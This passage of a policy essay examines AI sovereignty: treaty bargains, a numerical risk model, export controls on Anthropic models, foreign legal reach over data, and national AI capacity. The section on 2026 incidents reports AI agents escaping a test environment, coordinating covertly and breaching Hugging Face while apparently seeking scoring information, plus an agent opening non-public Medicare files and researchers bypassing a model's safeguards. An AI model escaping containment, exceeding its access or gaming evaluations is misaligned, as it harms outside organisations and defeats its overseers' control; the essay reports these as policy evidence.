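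The phrase *sovereignty bargain* describes the exchange more modestly. *Sovereignty in World Ecopolitics* (Litfin, 1997), a review of research on environmental agreements, divides sovereignty into authority, control and legitimacy and argues that states had gained on some and lost on others. *The Sovereignty Wars* (Brookings, 2017), a book about the United States by the political scientist Stewart Patrick, instead uses authority, autonomy (the ability to decide and act independently) and influence (the capacity to advance one's interests). In Patrick's version of the bargain, a state gives up some autonomy, and only rarely authority, for more influence. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the United States gave up a whole class of weapons and gained a means of restraining their spread that it could not have had alone.

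Patrick opens with a debate about the League of Nations in Boston in March 1919. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who opposed the League's founding covenant as drafted, said he had never understood "how you can preserve a fence by taking it down". A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, answered that this was a fair point if the object was to preserve the fence, but that to preserve the fruit, one could run the fence round two orchards instead of one. Lodge was defending his country's freedom to decide, while Lowell was defending what it hoped to achieve with that freedom. A year later the Senate rejected the treaty that contained the covenant.

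### The argument applied to AI

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made a short version of this argument about AI on 22 September 2026, after his country joined the appeal published by Finland. He wrote that because AI's risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The appeal suggests that the proposed institution could convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. That would benefit a country with no AI company, which today has no right to a meeting when a laboratory in California trains a much more capable model.

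Camelli and de Mooij (2026) describe the imbalance behind this wish in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They argue that AI concentrates capabilities in a few states and firms but spreads the consequences across borders. They cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. The paper calls on UN members to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to make their national rules compatible but not uniform. Norway, whose prime minister later helped to initiate the September appeal, funded the paper. The figures support the claim that many countries face risks they cannot control. They also suggest that a deal between two or three governments could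 remove much of the danger without the other 150 taking part.

Belli and Bhinder argue that sovereignty and cooperation reinforce each other in *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization. They define cooperative digital sovereignty as a country's ability to build, regulate and profit from AI and other digital technology in line with its own priorities, partly by using open-source software and working with partners it trusts. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the member states' position. Its definition makes the conclusion too easy, because cooperation can hardly weaken a kind of sovereignty that includes cooperation among its means. Belli and Bhinder are more persuasive about the conditions under which cooperation strengthens sovereignty. They recommend interoperability and open-source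 software where trust is limited, because both make it easier to switch partners. They also warn that open models can reproduce dependence if a few companies still own the computers.

Participants in a workshop reported in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* recognised that cross-border cloud services already challenge national regulatory sovereignty. A state deciding whether to sign a treaty should therefore compare its control under the treaty with the partial control it has now. The participants still preferred voluntary frameworks and technical standards that respect national laws, so they did not think states' limited control justified handing over authority.

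### Ten states and one risk

An invented example shows how the exchange could work. Suppose ten states host AI developers, and each state has a 2% chance per year of causing an incident that harms all ten. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without any incident is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one is 18.3%. Stricter rules would cut a state's own risk to 0.5%.

| States that adopt the stricter rules | Yearly chance of at least one incident |
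|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| One | 17.0% |
| Five | 11.8% |
| Nine | 6.3% |
| All ten | 4.9% |

A state that tightens its rules alone removes about 7% of the danger it faces. If all ten states do so, they remove nearly three quarters of the danger, and most of each state's protection comes from rules it had no power to make.

Suppose also that an incident would cost each state €10 billion and that the stricter rules cost each state €300 million a year. A state that tightened its rules alone would reduce its expected losses by about €125 million, less than the rules cost it. If all ten tighten their rules, each reduces its expected losses by about €1.34 billion. But once the other nine have done so, a state that quietly relaxes its own rules saves €300 million and adds only about €143 million to its expected losses. Every government would want the agreement and would also have a reason to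 break it. The treaty works only if the trust, reports or trade a state loses after a breach are worth more to it than the €157 million difference.

These sums leave out the loss of sovereignty. A government might reasonably value its freedom to set its own rules at more than the roughly €1 billion it gains each year. The comparison is easier for a state that would have wanted the stricter rules anyway, since it gives up only the freedom to choose different rules later.

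An eleventh state with no AI developer, but just as exposed, also faces a risk of 18.3%. No law it passes on how companies train models would change that figure. If the other ten reach an agreement, its risk falls to 4.9% whether or not it signs. That would make it safer, but it would gain control only if the treaty gave it usable rights, such as access to incident reports, a vote on the safety standard or a complaints procedure. With these, it could gain the most sovereignty of any state, because it has no training runs for the treaty to restrict.

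A state can also reduce the damage by itself. If better cybersecurity halved the cost of an incident, the state's expected annual loss would fall from about €1.83 billion to €0.91 billion without a treaty. The treaty alone would reduce it to €0.49 billion, and the two together to €0.24 billion. Domestic defence is a serious alternative to an agreement, though it works better against a cyberattack than against an engineered disease.

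### Incidents in 2026

The example assumes that a developer in one country can accidentally harm people in another. Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, make this assumption more plausible.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it recounted in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR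 concluded that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, and less for the answers.

Both companies are headquartered in the United States, so Washington could have dealt with this breach without a treaty. The other incident crossed a border, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government could not have ordered OpenAI to supervise its agents differently in California. But it did control the portal, and stronger access controls might have kept the agent out whatever the company did. Australia signed the September appeal.

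The July breach also shows the limits of a simple reporting duty. A treaty requiring governments to report serious incidents within three days would have given no early warning, because OpenAI did not identify its agents as the source until a week after the attack ended. Delays at other companies were longer. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches during evaluations that went back to April. Rules on how companies isolate and monitor agents under test would address the cause more directly, but they would also intrude further into how companies in other states work, and those states would probably ask for more in return.

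These incidents are good evidence that careless testing can affect outsiders, and the Medicare case shows that those outsiders can include a foreign government. They are much weaker evidence of how often this will happen or how bad it could get. They also do not show that an agreement would have prevented the incidents, since OpenAI already had its own reasons to keep its agents contained and still failed.

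### Holdouts, weak signatories and leading states

A state that stays out of an agreement can benefit from the lower risk without accepting the restrictions. In the ten-state example, one holdout that keeps its 2% risk raises the joint risk from 4.9% to 6.3%, which the other nine might tolerate. But developers who dislike the rules might move to the holdout. If that raised its own risk to about 14.5%, the joint risk would return to 18.3%, and the nine would have accepted restrictions without reducing it.

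A treaty can press states to join by restricting trade with those that stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from trading certain chemicals with states that have not joined. American chemical companies, which stood to lose exports, lobbied for the United States to ratify it, and the Senate gave its approval in April 1997, days before the convention took effect. An AI treaty could similarly close its members' markets to models from states outside it. This would work less well for AI, because anyone can copy an open-weight model across a border. Members would also have less leverage over the United States if it stayed out, because American companies design most of the chips that the members would need.

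Weaker states complain instead that stronger ones write the terms. Private companies can add to this imbalance. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages give them political influence. A health ministry that relies on a foreign company for its AI model might hesitate to support a rule the company opposes.

Defenders of agreements reply that strong states and their companies set the terms anyway. A small country that imports its AI already lives with safety choices made abroad, and a treaty at least gives it a vote. This is a fair reply if the vote can influence the terms. India and China stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, until richer members agreed in 1990 to a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. They had this leverage because their future production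 could have undone everyone else's cuts. A country with no AI developer cannot make that threat. It would have to bargain together with others, or offer something that AI companies need, such as electricity, minerals or customers. If it can do neither, it should sign only a treaty that gives it rights it can use and an easy way to withdraw.

Leading states may expect to do better alone. The ten-state example does not show this because it divides the risk equally. Suppose instead that two states account for all of it, each with a 9.6% yearly chance. The joint risk is again 18.3%. One leading state can cut the total to 11.8% by reducing its own risk by three quarters, without anyone else's agreement. If both do so, the total falls to 4.7%. Commitments by the other eight would not change the total. Each leading state therefore needs only one partner, and a bilateral deal would give it almost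 everything that a worldwide treaty could, with fewer outsiders inspecting its laboratories.

A leading state also has reasons to refuse its one potential partner. Sharing information about safety can reveal how a model works, and a limit on training helps whichever rival is behind. The Trump administration talks about AI as a race that one country will win outright. If that is right, and the winner could then control what everyone else does with AI, a state confident of winning would gain little by limiting itself now. This reasoning holds only if the state's lead is large and lasting, and if the state can turn it into control over others before a serious accident occurs, since winning would not undo the accident. The channel Washington agreed with Beijing in September suggests that even a government that talks this way sees some use in knowing about its rival's incidents.

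### Where the argument holds

The argument works best for harms that begin in one country and spread before the victims can respond, such as attacks by escaped AI agents on computers abroad or a contagious disease made with a model's help. In these cases, one government's laws reach only part of the cause, and another's reach the rest.

The argument is weak for harms that a state can prevent at home. If a triage model misses emergencies or a tutoring model upsets children, the ministry can test it, refuse to buy it or take it out of service. International help with testing might save money, but the country does not need to limit its own choices to get it. A treaty against using AI to spy on a country's own citizens would reduce the government's control, and the case for it rests on the citizens' rights.

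The argument is clearest for states whose AI developers are too small to determine the outcome alone, since these states depend on what others do and can offer limits on their own conduct in exchange for limits on theirs. Countries without developers would be safer under an effective agreement among the countries that have them, but they would gain control only through the rights it gives them. The argument holds for the United States and China where each fears an accident in the other's laboratories more than it values freedom of action in its own, because the other's commitment is then the most valuable part of an agreement.

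Even an agreement that met all these conditions would protect a country only from what its parties had promised to prevent. It would not help a health ministry whose foreign supplier doubles the price of its AI model or stops providing it.

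## What dependence on foreign private AI providers costs a state

A state that buys AI models, cloud computing or chips from a foreign private company keeps its full legal sovereignty, including the power to ban the product. But it can lose effective control, because the company decides whether the product runs, what it costs and how it behaves, and the company's home government can overrule the company. Neither needs the approval of the buyer's parliament.

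### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, so the company gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans.

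The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the US Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report based on a copy. He cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

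- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence where an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick used the second provision to restrict users from every country, so a rule about hostile intelligence services also cut off customers in Canada and Kenya.

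It is doubtful that he had this power. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government would probably reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

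The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the administration said the company had not taken the concerns seriously. But if Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order took a tool away from America's allies without keeping the reported capability from anyone.

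Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter letting a list of approved organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again. Fable stayed under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

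Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so the practical damage was probably modest for most foreign users. A hospital that used the older Claude Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected, but one whose software switched automatically to the newest model could have lost its service on a Friday evening. The precedent matters more. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and the same legal reasoning would apply to any American model that a foreign ministry uses.

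The settlement also gave Washington more influence. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government testing. Foreign governments had lost the same service, but the company offered them no comparable commitments.

### Staged access to models with strong cyber capabilities

Allied governments had already been competing for access to the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed the first Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and limited it to selected organisations so that they could fix the flaws before criminals found them. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that most of the companies were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. The EU's institutions had no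 access.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in systems that European banks and public services use every day, but that no European institution could see the findings. Europeans could still benefit indirectly, because when an American company fixes a flaw in its own software, its foreign customers get the fix too. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European Commission replied that its enforcement powers would start in August and that it would then make sure it got access if needed.

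In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the June order complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but could not access the newer Mythos 5.1. The Commission credited "constructive engagement", and its new powers under the AI Act may have helped. But those powers cover models on the EU market, so a company that keeps its most sensitive model off that market may have no obligations to the Commission.

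Britain started from a much better position. Its AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded government body for testing AI, and leading developers have voluntarily agreed to let it test models before release. It was among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration said it wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. That is a reasonable concern, but a request alone was enough to keep a new model from the institute.

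The White House restored UK access in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain recovered its access because Washington valued the relationship, and a country with no testing institute and little influence in Washington would have had much less leverage.

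### Foreign legal reach over data

A provider's home government can also obtain data that foreign customers store with the provider. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not apply to data stored in Ireland. Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Investigators still need a warrant from a judge to read the contents of someone's messages, so the act does not give American officials a general right to search foreign databases.

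In June 2025 a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said that he could not, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded and complies with legally valid ones. His answer undercut a common sales argument for "sovereign" cloud services, that data are safe from foreign courts if the servers are in the customer's country, although it revealed nothing new about the law.

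European law restricts such transfers. Under Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. A company that receives a CLOUD Act warrant for a European patient's records may therefore have to break one law or the other. Its headquarters, staff and most of its assets are usually in the United States, which gives it a reason to comply with the warrant.

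Encryption solves only part of the problem. A ministry that stores records abroad can encrypt them and keep the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. But an AI model usually has to process a question in plain text to answer it. If a nurse types in a patient's symptoms, the provider receives them in readable form and may keep them.

A state can gain practical power over foreign companies by accepting obligations in an agreement, as Britain did with the United States. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make reciprocal data-access deals with other governments, and its agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022. British investigators can now send orders for data directly to American companies, and American orders under the agreement may not target people in Britain. That protection is incomplete, because both governments kept their other legal means of obtaining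 data. By October 2024 Britain had made about 20,000 requests and the United States 63, according to a US Justice Department report to Congress.

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague over its investigations of Americans and Israelis. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies need permission to provide services to people under such sanctions. On 15 May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

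Many people took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court, which the company denied. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and a spokesperson said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are compatible, since the official lost his account while the court kept its service, but they leave open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. The case therefore does not prove that an American company shut down an international court, but it shows that sanctions against one official can force changes in the computer systems of an institution that the United States never joined, and that the official's European employer could not shield him.

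The effects spread beyond email. Washington sanctioned more of the court's staff later that year, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou, who told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that a booking site had cancelled his hotel reservation in France. Both his job and the hotel were in Europe. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company.

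A health ministry could face a similar danger if a minister or hospital supplier appeared on a sanctions list and an AI company's lawyers decided to withdraw from the whole contract as a precaution. Companies often go further than sanctions require because the penalties are severe and one customer's business is worth little by comparison. The reported facts don't suggest that Microsoft did this to the court.

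### Physical exposure

The servers that run a foreign provider's services can also become military targets. Stauffacher writes that cloud companies' very large ("hyperscale") data centres in the Gulf were struck during the June 2026 hostilities, on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. He says the outages disrupted banking, payments, transport and logistics in neighbouring states that had no part in the war. He relies on an analysis by his own foundation, so the date and the extent of the damage need confirmation from the operators or the press.

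The mechanism he describes is plausible even without the details. Cloud companies put many customers on the same machines, so a hospital's records may sit beside an army's logistics software. The hospital's government cannot tell from its contract who the other customers are. An attacker that regards the data centre as a military target will harm all of them, and a state that bought only a triage tool may be affected by another country's war.

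State-owned data centres can fail too. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon knocked out 647 public systems. Location and backups matter more than ownership for this risk, so a state could reduce it considerably by requiring copies in several countries.

### Price, terms and model behaviour

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic had added a filter to block the technique that Amazon had found. The company admitted that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. Subscribers on most plans could use Fable for up to half their weekly allowance until 7 July and had to pay with credits after that. Since launch, Anthropic had required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

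The company gave a reason for the data rule and the filter, and the filter came out of its work with the US government. A ministry in another country could accept the new product or stop using it. If the country's patient-confidentiality law barred suppliers from keeping clinical notes for a month, the ministry would have had to get the law changed, find another model or break the law.

The more it costs a customer to leave, the more a supplier can impose. Suppose a ministry pays €10 million a year under a five-year contract, and a rival offers an equally good model at the same price. Moving every hospital to the rival would cost a one-time €20 million. At renewal, the supplier can charge up to €14 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. If the hospitals used common data formats and moving cost only €5 million, the limit would be €11 million a year.

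A government can also use its courts. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over price rises that followed the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot, to its office software. The price of the standard personal plan had risen by 45%. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had not properly told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could keep the old plan, without Copilot, at the old price. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Australia could do this because Microsoft has customers and assets there and wants to keep selling. A small country whose market matters little to the company would find it harder, and a law that drives the supplier away would leave its hospitals without the tool.

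### Dependence and treaty obligations compared

The table compares dependence with the hypothetical three-day notification treaty.

| | Buying from a foreign private provider | Joining the notification treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The ministry agrees to the contract, but has no say in later orders from the provider's government | The state agrees to the text before it takes effect |
| Notice | None for foreign users in June 2026 | Members negotiate changes in advance |
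| Reciprocity | The buyer has no matching power over the supplier's state | Every member has the same duty |
| Exit | Lawful under the contract, but replacing the product may take months | Lawful after a notice period, with the loss of other members' reports |
| Complaint | The company, or a court in its home country | Other members, or a body that the treaty sets up |

On this comparison, the treaty interferes less with the state's control than the contract does, though the treaty is a mild one. The safety panel described earlier could rule that a faulty model must be withdrawn, and a hospital would then lose its model just as it would have under the June order, with the same immediate effect on patients. But the state would have had a vote on the panel's powers and a chance to argue its case, and its own officials would carry out the ruling.

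Consent is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. A ministry that chose an American supplier knew, or should have known, that the supplier was subject to American law. An importer accepts some foreign control by choosing to import, much as a state accepts a treaty's limits by signing. But a state can read a treaty and know roughly what it has accepted. No careful lawyer reading the Export Administration Regulations in May 2026 would have told a client that using a chatbot in Nairobi might require an American licence.

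A foreign ministry could sue in an American court, as Legion LegalTech did, and American judges sometimes rule against their government. The ministry's own government could instead complain to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on services limits how members may restrict trade but makes an exception for essential security interests. Since December 2019 the organisation's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases, so a state that loses can block a ruling by appealing against it. In practice, a country with a grievance about the June order would have had to ask, as Britain did in September.

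People who oppose AI treaties to protect sovereignty rarely count these costs. They can fairly reply that a ministry can change suppliers without asking other governments, while a treaty constrains a state's laws as well as its purchases.

Dependence on foreign AI providers is an argument for agreements about supply, such as a promise to give thirty days' notice before cutting off a public health service. It supports other AI treaties only so far as they include such terms. A safety treaty does not secure supply, and no treaty would limit what the US Commerce Department does unless the United States joined it.

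### What foreign suppliers add, and what contracts can do

The main reply to the arguments above, which has some force, is that a country without the model would have had no access to lose. A Rwandan clinic that uses an imported tool for a second opinion can do something it could not do before, even if the tool is unavailable for 19 days. Dependence leaves the clinic worse off overall only if the interruption does more harm than the tool did good, for example because nurses have stopped practising the skills it replaced.

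Foreign suppliers can even protect a state's ability to govern. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that public bodies could store their data in cloud services abroad. In June, Microsoft reported that a Russian missile had hit a government data centre early in the war, while ministries kept working from copies in data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft was one of the companies hosting the data and had an interest in the story, but the logic is sound. Ukraine gave up some control over where its data were stored, but kept far more control over its territory than it would have if it had lost its records.

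A ministry can limit the risk through contracts that require a notice period, a cap on price rises, the right to stay on an older version of the model, and the return of its data in a format that another supplier can read. It can also set up its software to switch to a second model if the first becomes unavailable. Legislation can supply some of these terms for customers who lack the bargaining power to get them. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers need to give no more than two months' notice to leave a cloud provider, and charges for switching will be banned from January 2027.

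Microsoft has made serious commitments to ease European concerns. In April 2025 it promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland, with legal rights for European partners to use them if necessary. But a company that loses in court must still obey the order, and Carniaux's answer to the Senate came less than two months after these promises. No contract can make a company break its home country's law, and many contracts excuse a supplier that stops work because its government has ordered it to.

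A second supplier therefore helps more if it comes from a second country. Suppose that in any year each company has a 5% chance of failing its customer for reasons of its own, and each home government has a separate 5% chance of cutting off its companies' foreign users. A ministry with one supplier has a 9.75% chance of losing its service. With two suppliers from the same country, the chance of losing both is 5.2%, because one government order can cut off both. With suppliers from two countries, it is about 1%. The June order named a single company, so a second American supplier would have been enough. But on 26 June, when Washington was letting Anthropic restore access only for American organisations, another American developer limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Mayer Brown notes.

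For most ministries, the obvious second country to buy from is China, whose companies are also subject to their government's orders. A ministry can avoid part of that problem by running an open-weight model on its own servers, where no foreign official can switch it off. It would then need the money, chips and engineers to keep the model working, and nobody abroad would be obliged to fix the model's mistakes.

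## Whether national or shared AI capacity can replace dependence

A state that dislikes both treaty obligations and a foreign company's terms can try to build its own AI. More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have backed them with dedicated computing capacity of their own, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). How self-sufficient a state can become varies by layer of the supply chain.

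### Which layers a middle-sized state can control

Energy is the easiest layer for governments to influence, because they issue permits and regulate the grid. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that getting power quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A country with spare electricity and fast permits can therefore attract data centres but may not control them. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate with Nvidia's chips, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026).

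Chips are the hardest part of AI capacity to build independently. Tanner and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. A single chip plant often costs more than $10 billion, according to the Atlas Institute (2025), and many take over five years to build. The EU wants 20% of world chip production by 2030, but even then it would probably need foreign designs and equipment. Most states can do no more than buy from several suppliers and keep spares.

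A state can run a basic cloud service for its most sensitive records. Saudi Arabia's data authority claims that the country's government cloud, DEEM, has saved more than five billion riyals. Competing with the commercial providers is much harder. American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies about 15%. GAIA-X, a Franco-German attempt to link European providers into one system, has struggled to deliver since its launch.

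Governments have more control over data, since they hold health, court and school records and can pay people to record languages that companies neglect. India's Bhashini programme collects speech and text in Indian languages from volunteers. But such data mainly improves local services and gives a state little leverage over frontier developers, who have already trained on most of the public internet.

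Whether a state can afford its own model depends on what it wants the model to do. *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut* (Anthony, 2025) gives modest figures for regional-language models: Singapore spent more than $50 million, and Taiwan started with about $7.4 million, though wider use may cost it billions. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* reports an estimate that a frontier model built jointly by allied states would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. That estimate comes from one analyst, but private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI last year alone, and Chatham House concludes that no middle power, meaning a state with diplomatic and economic weight but no leading frontier developer, can match American or Chinese spending.

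Skilled people take longer to acquire than computers, and they can leave. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already emigrated and may not return. Training a few dozen officials to test and buy AI well is more realistic than bringing researchers home, and a ministry needs such officials whichever supplier it uses.

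### A model for dividing the budget

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat the choice among these layers as a budgeting problem. Both work for the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their model, a planner divides a budget B among data (D), computing (C), models (M) and norms (N), which means how well AI fits local languages and values. Each capacity runs from 0 to 1. Spending x on data, for example, produces

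D = 1 − e^(−ax)

where a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Early spending achieves the most and later spending adds less and less. Computing and norms follow the same formula, but models gain an extra term, θDC, up to a maximum of 1, because a country needs both data and computers to train one. Suppose θ is 0.5. A country with half capacity in both data and computing adds 0.125 to its control over models, while one with 0.9 in data and 0.1 in computing adds only 0.045.

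A weighted average of the four capacities gives a sovereignty score, S. The planner also chooses openness, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full integration), and maximises

αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

without spending more than B. Here α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers, and λ is how much the planner minds that risk.

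Two rules follow. The planner should spend until the last rupee adds the same amount to S in every area that receives money. Openness should rise until its extra benefit equals its extra cost, which gives

O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

or the nearest limit if the answer falls below 0 or above 1. With α at 0.7, g at 1, k at 9 and λp at 1, the best openness is 0.19. If an agreement with the supplier's government halved the exposure cost, it would rise to 0.49. This is one place where international agreements could enter the model. Singh and Sengupta make a similar point about Microsoft's investment in G42, which came with an assurance agreement between the two governments.

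They judge that India has a foothold in data and computing, some progress on norms and little control over models. They recommend pairing funding for language data with time on public computers, and building specialised models for health or farming before attempting a frontier one. They also recommend running sensitive public services inside India, under contracts with exit terms. For Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have more money and place a high value on sovereignty, they recommend heavy spending on data and computing together, while staying open to foreign technology with safeguards.

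These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on Singh and Sengupta's judgement as much as on the equations, because the two did not calculate an optimum for any country. Their claim that isolation and full openness are rarely best also depends on the parameter values. In the example above, isolation is best under the formula when λp is 2.7 or higher, and full openness is best when it is 0.27 or lower.

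Their spending test for India has a more basic problem. They take 1987 estimates that raising one rupee of public money costs the economy 1.54 to 2.17 rupees, divide by an α of 0.7, and say programmes should meet a threshold of 2.2 to 3.1. But S is a score, and nobody can compare it with rupees until a government decides how many rupees a point of sovereignty is worth.

The model also leaves out several things that matter for this choice:

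- Openness does not affect capacity. A country that cut itself off would keep the same computing power in the model, although India and the Gulf states import their chips.
- The first rupee always does the most good. But half the computers needed to train a frontier model do not produce half a frontier model, so a state with a small budget may do better to concentrate it or share costs with others.
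- The cost of exposure rises smoothly with openness. In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers lost two models at once.
- There is no time in the model, although chips wear out and models go out of date. Singh and Sengupta themselves warn that updates can bring foreign dependence back into a model that a state once controlled.

### Adapting open-weight models

A cheaper route is to download a model's weights and train it further on local material, as Singapore's SEA-LION project does for Southeast Asian languages. According to Anthony, the government first asked where foreign AI served its citizens worst, and found that commercial models handled English much better than the region's languages. The government paid for data and training expertise and was willing to use data centres abroad.

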